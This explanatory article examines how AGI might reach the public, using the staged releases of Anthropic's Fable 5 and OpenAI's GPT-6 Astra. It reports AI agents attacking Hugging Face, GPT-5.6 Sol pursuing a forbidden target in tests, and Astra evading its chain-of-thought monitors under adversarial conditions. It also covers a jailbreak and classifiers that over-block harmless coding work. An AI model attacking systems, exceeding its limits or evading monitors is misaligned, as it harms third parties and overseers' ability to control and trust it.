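# Whether AGI will be released to the general public, and what the GPT-6 release showed

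## What AGI and public release mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. If one of them succeeds, will the public be able to use it, and if so, when and in what form? Forecasters often tied this question to GPT-6 when it was still a future OpenAI model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in that family, on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

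Whether AGI will be released to the general public depends equally on how AGI is defined and what counts as public release. The public has had AGI since 2023 under the loosest definitions, but no company has shown that AGI exists under the strictest ones. A company can release a model to a few vetted organisations, to paying subscribers, to everyone with an account, or to anyone who wants to download it.

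### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" rules out a tool that only helps a person do a job. The definition doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, at what cost, or whether anyone outside the company can use it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a shorter definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson objects that it doesn't specify which humans, at what, and with what tools.

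Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, uses a much stricter definition of AGI. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he reserves the term for a system "at least as good as the best human X'ers", where X stands for any cognitive task, skill or job. A model that argued cases better than 95% of lawyers would not qualify, nor would one that matched the best people in every field except one.

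The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, compares AI with good professionals instead of the best ones. The survey behind its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined AGI as a "commercially available AI system" that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote to the post sets a higher standard, "top human performance", but a looser scope, "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

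The same system can be AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a company trains a model that beats the best human specialist at every cognitive task, but lets only its own staff use it. The model is AGI by Kokotajlo's definition, and probably by OpenAI's charter too, unless most economically valuable work is physical. It is not AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because nobody can buy it, and it still would not be if the company sold it at ten times the cost of human labour.

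So the definition of AGI can settle the question of public access before anyone looks at the evidence. Under the Institute's definition, a system must be on the market to count as AGI, though the seller might still sell only to vetted firms. Under Kokotajlo's, an AGI could exist for a long time without the public knowing.

Some people define AGI more loosely. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. On that basis, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, since the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. According to R&D World's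 *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, considered AGI achieved if an AI agent could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. In the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

A more detailed test does not necessarily measure usefulness better. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by 80,000 Hours, describes the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict because it requires robotics, and too lax because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific insight. A model could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

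Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has criticised the term AGI but still uses it. Shortly before Astra came out, he called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources, and said that declaring it would have no significance, Information Age reported. Fortune (2025) had quoted him the previous summer calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Yet days before the podcast came out, he said in a TIME interview, summarised in Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. An announcement of AGI is therefore weak evidence about a model and has no particular consequence for who may use it. The model's abilities and who has access to it are easier to check.

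### Weights, safeguards and thresholds

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. People use it through an app such as ChatGPT, and programs use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send requests and receive answers. API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers, lists starting prices of $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produces. A job that sends 200,000 tokens of documents and gets 20,000 back costs about $3 at those rates.

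Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can inspect it, refuse it or close the account. Safeguards include both these controls and the protections trained into the model itself. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to respect security boundaries, made it harder for users to talk it out of its refusals, and added automated checks that try to block harmful responses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed the company's warning that these checks might flag legitimate work and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task run through the API stops.

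A developer's safety policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that determine how strong a model's safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it must do the same during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's own leadership decides whether to accept the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees that decision.

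Astra was the first model OpenAI graded Critical, for its cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Before OpenAI was sure of the grade, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out the Critical level.

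A threshold of this kind is based on danger in a particular field, not on generality. A company applying such a policy would hold a model back because of what it could do to computer networks, for example, whether or not anyone called it AGI. A narrow hacking system could therefore cross the threshold, and a very general system could in principle stay below it, though its broad competence makes that harder to imagine.

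### The rungs of access

OpenAI's charter commits the company to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". A company could try to keep that promise without giving outsiders access to the model, for instance by selling medicines the model helped design. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) went further and wrote that OpenAI aims to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He also wrote that he could imagine periods when the company would trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience. Several arrangements are possible between keeping a model inside the company and letting anyone copy it.

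| Rung | Who can use the model | What the developer switches off | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's own staff and automated systems | As little as the developer chooses, within its safety policy | Yes, at once |
| Trusted access | Organisations or people the developer has vetted | Often less than for the public | Yes, by ending a user's approval |
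| Paid public access | Anyone who pays for a subscription or the API | Help with the most dangerous requests | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| Free access | Anyone who can open an account | The same requests, and often the largest model and heavy use | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing for certain, since users can retrain the model to drop its refusals | No |

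Public release, meaning that any member of the public can use the model without vetting, begins at the third rung. A rung that admits more people does not always offer more of the model, and trusted access is the clearest case. Enterprise members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) describes as gated, got Astra some days before other users. A related scheme, Daybreak Blue, has a more lasting purpose. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI would confine its strongest cyber tools to an approved group of security experts there, who could use them to confirm flaws and study harmful software. These experts can therefore use Astra for work that an ordinary subscriber cannot.

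The step from paid to free access matters because most of the public does not pay. OpenAI said that after the first selected organisations, Astra would go to the paid ChatGPT plans (Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise), the API and two cloud services. It did not list free accounts, and GPT-6 reached all ChatGPT users only in October, as smaller models. GPT-6 therefore counts as public whether the test is paid or free access, but the models available at each level differ considerably in strength.

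At every level of release except the last, the developer can later withdraw access. For example, users of GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model with a devoted following, lost access to it. Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to ‘increase efforts on developing personal AGI’* reported that in May 2026 many of them complained, in reply to a post by Altman about "personal AGI", that they had already had it and that OpenAI had taken it away. A company could withdraw an AGI that people reach through its servers in the same way.

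Open weights remove that control, which brings both benefits and risks. OpenAI was once nervous about publishing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and Altman's statement of principles calls that worry misplaced in retrospect. But GPT-2 was weak, so its harmlessness is poor evidence about a system that can break into well-defended networks. If a developer publishes the weights of such a system and then discovers a danger, it cannot recall the copies. For that reason, Kokotajlo stops short of proposing open weights, although he wants far more openness than companies now offer. He proposes that the public should know what the newest systems can do, and that at least ten thousand outside researchers should get monitored API access to every model a company still uses internally, while the weights are kept from terrorists. Under such a scheme, the public would know that AGI existed,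 but most people would still be unable to use it.

### Three delays

Arguments about how far the public lags behind the companies often mix up three intervals. Suppose a company's model first acquires an ability on 1 January, the company announces it on 1 June, subscribers can use it from 1 July, and free users get something comparable in October. The delay from capability to announcement is five months, and the delay from announcement to availability is one month. The internal lead, the time from when the model acquires the ability to when the public can use it, is therefore six months, and free users wait another three.

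The delay between capability and announcement is the hardest for outsiders to measure, because they learn late or never when it began. Kokotajlo guesses, without giving data, that it is typically about three to nine months. He also predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep their secret for longer than that, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder, and governments shutting them down.

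AI companies sometimes announce a result without releasing the model behind it. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a long-standing conjecture on the Erdős unit distance problem, a geometry question from 1946, but the model remained inside the company. The wait was short for Astra, which OpenAI wrote about publicly on 7 August and gave to selected organisations on 3 September, 27 days later. OpenAI had Astra's capabilities internally for at least those 27 days, since the model was already capable enough to alarm its testers by 7 August, but the dates don't show how much earlier it had reached that level.

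The last delay is between the best model going on sale and most people using it. Price, the free tier's smaller models and employers all contribute. OpenAI, for example, shipped Astra to enterprise customers with access off by default, so employees had to wait for an administrator to enable it. This delay can last indefinitely, because some people stay with an older or cheaper model for as long as they can, as the GPT-4o loyalists wanted to. A company could therefore sell an AGI to the public the week it was ready, and a year later most people might still be using a weaker model.

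## How a frontier model reaches the public in stages

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and its developer rarely releases it to everyone as soon as training ends. The developer first tests it for dangerous abilities, judges whether it has reached a capability threshold, and adds safeguards. Outside testers and vetted partners then get access, followed by paying customers and finally people with free accounts. Companies write their own release policies, and they sometimes skip a step or never offer the model to free users. A company that built an AGI would probably release it in a similar way.

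### The steps from training to free access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. When staff start using the model in their own work, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and monitors it closely. Outside users could also deliberately misuse the model on a large scale, so the company adds safeguards against that before external deployment.

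Management can stop a model at any of these stages, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sometimes requires it to. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of them, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. A model reaches that level in self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Many systems that deserved to be called AGI would meet the first condition. The halt can be short, since OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing the model's Critical grade.

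Tests for dangerous abilities often use a version of the model trained not to refuse, since refusals could hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two forms of one model, describes such tests at length. In one exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and a person skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. All the pairs could use Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

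Anthropic regarded this as its strongest piece of evidence that the model might replace scarce expertise. The evidence is weak, however, because only six pairs took part and none worked without the model. The graders also estimated the time saved rather than measuring it.

Anthropic judges results like these against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. The company's subject experts write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but said this was much less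 clear than for earlier models, and it still restricted the public version's answers on biology.

Anthropic (2023) introduced the policy behind these thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it many times since. A revision that took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5, changed the definition of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger more closely, and there is no evidence that it did so to allow the model's release. But a company that writes, revises and applies its own threshold could change it for that reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

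OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections before the leadership decides. The evidence can remain inconclusive for weeks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level 25 days after writing that it could not rule this out.

A rival's release can also change the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework could allow the company to release a model that posed "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, a decision based partly on this argument needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company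 to its public mission. The trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer.

The next step is to build the safeguards, which can delay a release because they take staff and computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before that launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams. OpenAI's new monitoring in the summer of 2026 required about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In that breach, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack and the early results on Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's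 monitoring and containment throughout training.

Outside testers usually get access to a model before customers do. Their findings can change a company's plans, and Anthropic considers them when making launch decisions, but the company still makes the decision. In November 2026, OpenAI began to give some testers a more established role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises and rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings.

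After the testers, the company gives access to vetted partners, who use the model for their own work, and then to paying customers. At this point, computing capacity matters as well as safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in its paid subscriptions for only two weeks because it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. Free users get access last because they use the same limited computing capacity and pay nothing. The company decides who gets access at each step, although a government can overrule it, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

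### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI first tried a staged release with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published the weights of only the smallest version, which had 124 million of them. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

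OpenAI had to stage the release by size because it could not recall weights once it had published them. Each smaller version gave it a chance to look for misuse before publishing the next. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it also concluded that people found the model's text convincing and that such text was hard to detect. The precaution was already less effective by then, because two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replica of the full model in August.

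OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and opened an API to selected developers on 11 June 2020. This let it cut off customers who misused the model, which it could not do with GPT-2. Developers had to join a waiting list until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI opened the API to anyone in the countries it served.

OpenAI did most of the staging for GPT-4 before the launch. The model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent about six months on safety work, with more than 50 outside experts helping to look for dangerous behaviour. On 14 March 2023 it opened GPT-4 to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, while developers again joined a waiting list. The public first learned of the model that day, about seven months after training ended. A release can therefore look immediate if counted from the announcement, even when it follows a long period of testing.

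### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

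The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

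Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to eventually release other models of the same class. It first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers. It planned to test these on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk, so that any mistakes would do less damage.

Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) described Fable 5 as the first widespread release from a significantly more powerful tier of models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 the same day. The two models have the same weights but differ in what Anthropic's systems allow users to do with them.

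Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests to Fable 5 in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one), and frontier AI development. When a classifier detects such a request in the Claude app, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. A program that sends the request through the API gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic reported that the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in all other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

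At first, only the Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate scheme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cyber ones, for selected biology researchers. The public therefore got the company's strongest model on most subjects, but roughly Opus 4.8 on hacking.

The classifier for AI development is the most relevant to the question of AGI. It covers work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it worries that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who lack adequate safeguards. The restriction also makes the model less useful to Anthropic's competitors, so it serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interest, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two motives. A company with an AGI could similarly sell a system that does most office work but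 won't help anyone build a rival.

Fable 5 stayed on sale for three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive came from the Department of Commerce, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

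The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It understood that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything new under that standard.

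According to Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June, researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The 12 June statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other available models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was a party to the dispute, and the government's reasoning is known mainly through Anthropic.

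Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which had lasted 18 days, and users regained access the next day. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and to reserve computing power for government research.

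Fable 5 was more restrictive when it came back, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* collected complaints from developers. One benchmark group, BridgeMind, reported that the model's score on its debugging test had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many tasks now went to Opus 4.8. Nobody had independently verified that figure. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that they had to buy extra credits.

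Access remained restricted after the dispute ended. In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its vetted cyber programme into three tiers, covering Mythos 5.1 and its other leading models, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. OpenAI had a similar arrangement by November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for advanced security work, could use GPT-6 Cyber at first. OpenAI planned to extend access to all the tier's approved customers over the following weeks, but not to the public.

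### How long the public has waited

The periods in the table start on the date a developer announced access for customers or partners, and exclude earlier safety testing. The free versions listed are often different models from the ones first announced.

| Model | First announced outside access | Open to anyone who pays | Open to free users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020, selected developers | 18 November 2021 (525 days) | 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched on a successor, GPT-3.5 (902 days) |
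| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Same day, through ChatGPT Plus | 13 May 2024, when free ChatGPT users began to get GPT-4o (426 days) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | Same day, with a smaller model once users reached a limit |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April 2026, selected organisations | 9 June 2026 (63 days) | Not among the plans at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | Within days | October 2026, as smaller GPT-6 models (4 to 8 weeks) |

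Several Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for some weeks before 7 April, so the first outside users had this level of ability more than 63 days before the public. Fable 5 is a newer model than Mythos Preview, so its release shows how long a level of ability took to reach the public, not how long one model took. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) made the same comparison, reporting that Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

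The delays have not shrunk steadily. Paying customers waited 17 months for GPT-3, no time for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and then nine weeks for a model of the Mythos class. The models' hacking ability explains the return of vetted access in 2026 more easily than a general change in companies' willingness to sell does. GPT-5.6 also began with a preview that involved the US government. Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026, 9to5Google reported.

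There are too few releases, nearly all from OpenAI, for an average to mean much. But they show that companies do not now routinely keep their best general models from paying customers for years after announcing them. If the first AGI followed the pattern of 2026, vetted organisations would get it first and subscribers would get it within days or a few months, with help on the most dangerous subjects removed. This approach would work badly for a model that was dangerous across many subjects, because the classifiers would have to block much of what made it useful.

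The wait for free users is harder to predict. It fell from well over a year to nothing with GPT-5, then rose again. The table treats a smaller model as equivalent to a large one, so its October date for GPT-6 does not mark the end of the wait for free users who wanted the largest model. Anthropic did not promise free users a date in its launch plans for Fable 5.

### Whether staging is marketing or only delays misuse

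Some people suspect that companies call a model dangerous in order to advertise it. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work on GPT-2, spreading fear and making the results harder for other scientists to reproduce. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that withholds a model gets publicity for its power, and outsiders cannot test the claim without access. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter account of the 2026 launch, said Anthropic had not disclosed details including the model's size, architecture and training data.

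The claims about Mythos Preview were easier to check than those about GPT-2. The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were real, and the maintainers of both programs fixed them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description that does not reveal the flaw. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the description by April. This is good evidence that the model could find serious flaws, but it does not show that safety was Anthropic's only motive for restricting the model.

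Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage to Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The first figure overstates what Anthropic gave up, because the company sets its own usage prices and free credits are a common way to win customers. Its behavior after the publicity had passed is better evidence of its motives. By the summer, it still reserved the full hacking ability for vetted users, and it accepted complaints from paying customers about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. If the restriction had been only a way to increase sales, Anthropic would probably have sold the full ability to everyone by then. But vetted access is also a paid product, so safety and marketing may both have been reasons for the restriction.

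The objection that staging only postpones misuse is harder to answer. Two people reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and Anthropic predicted in April 2026 that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread to developers less committed to safety. Safeguards can also fail. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's protections without finding a universal jailbreak, one that allows a wide range of harmful uses. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

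A delay can still do some good if defenders use the time. On the day Anthropic announced the project, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Cyber suggest what defenders could do with that time. Its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla had begun to release fixes by the time OpenAI announced the model. The model also helped produce working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. CNA reported that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. An attacker who gets a comparable model later will find fewer openings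 if the maintainers accept the repairs and people install them.

This defence works for software because people can patch it. It is much weaker for biology, where a few months' warning does little to make people resistant to a new disease. A company worried about its AGI's biological abilities would gain less from giving vetted partners a short head start, and would have more reason to restrict those abilities until it trusted its safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, but it called this a temporary measure and hoped to narrow it as soon as possible.

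## How GPT-6 was released

GPT-6 is a family of three OpenAI models, which from largest to smallest are Astra, Sol and Luna. OpenAI released them over about five weeks in September and October 2026. Free ChatGPT users got Luna, and most paid chat ran on Sol. Astra went to API customers and to subscribers above the cheapest paid plan, but OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber abilities for vetted defenders. In late September the company shelved an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was dissatisfied with the model's behavior. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

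### What Altman expected of GPT-6

In August 2025, less than two weeks after GPT-5 came out, Altman told reporters that GPT-6 would follow it faster than GPT-5 had followed GPT-4. CNBC reported that he gave no date and emphasised memory, because he thought people wanted a ChatGPT that knew them and adapted to them. The gap did shrink, from nearly 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

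That autumn, on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Altman said GPT-5 showed the first small signs of an AI doing new science, and that GPT-6 might be able to do it properly. In a TIME interview shortly before the launch, he said he expected AGI, as he understood it, within the year.

In 2025, Altman described GPT-6 as a more personal product for ordinary users and possibly a tool for scientists. But its ability to break into computers was the biggest factor in who could use it first.

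### The Critical grade and the August pauses

OpenAI slowed some of its training before it first wrote about Astra. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems, restrict their network access, expand monitoring and raise the standards for alignment. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, while some larger runs stayed on hold.

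On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber abilities had reached the Critical level. It published this conclusion the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on the tools and networks the model could reach, and stronger protection for its weights. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alert the security team if they detect a risky action.

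The halt was partial, since work that met the requirements could continue. OpenAI also promised to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

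Some of the evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. OpenAI also built a test from 20 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It chose recently disclosed flaws because Astra might have seen older ones in its training data. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

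By then OpenAI had restarted its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra (on 28 August), but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. OpenAI announced the Critical grade and, in the same post, judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Most of the delay therefore came before the grade. The wait after the formal announcement was two days, but OpenAI had already been delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

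OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To test for misuse, the company tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model still complied with some requests, OpenAI also used separate classifiers. It made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk.

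OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving its models very hard hacking exercises and placing a tempting target nearby that they were supposed to leave alone. In the tests described on 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the target 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI gave Sol's figure as 48% for what appears to be the same kind of test. Astra's result would be a large improvement on either figure, but OpenAI designed the test after the July attack and ran it on its own model. The result shows that Astra avoided a known mistake, but it is weaker evidence of how Astra would act in situations nobody had thought to test.

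### Astra goes on sale

On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers would get it that day and other paying customers later, but that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would not get it. The wider release took at most ten days. In a post the following week, OpenAI said Astra was available in the API, in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for longer professional tasks.

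Subscribers could use Astra within their existing allowances and buy credits if they needed more. Those on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans also got a version called Astra Pro. API customers could pay double the standard price for answers up to twice as fast.

Everyone who paid got Astra with limits on hacking. OpenAI let it review code for security flaws and fix them, but trained it to refuse more advanced tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. Security workers often need that proof to help them decide which of many possible flaws to fix first.

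OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber work. It planned to extend access to more approved defenders over the following weeks through Daybreak Blue.

The safeguards for ordinary users covered more than hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model handled requests for help with violence or fraud more safely, refused fewer harmless requests, and applied limits for users under 18 more consistently.

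One of the safeguards is a set of automated monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions, including when customers use it, and stop a task if the model seems to be doing something it shouldn't. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that Astra could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly meant that testers had told it to try. But the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, and in other tests it broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

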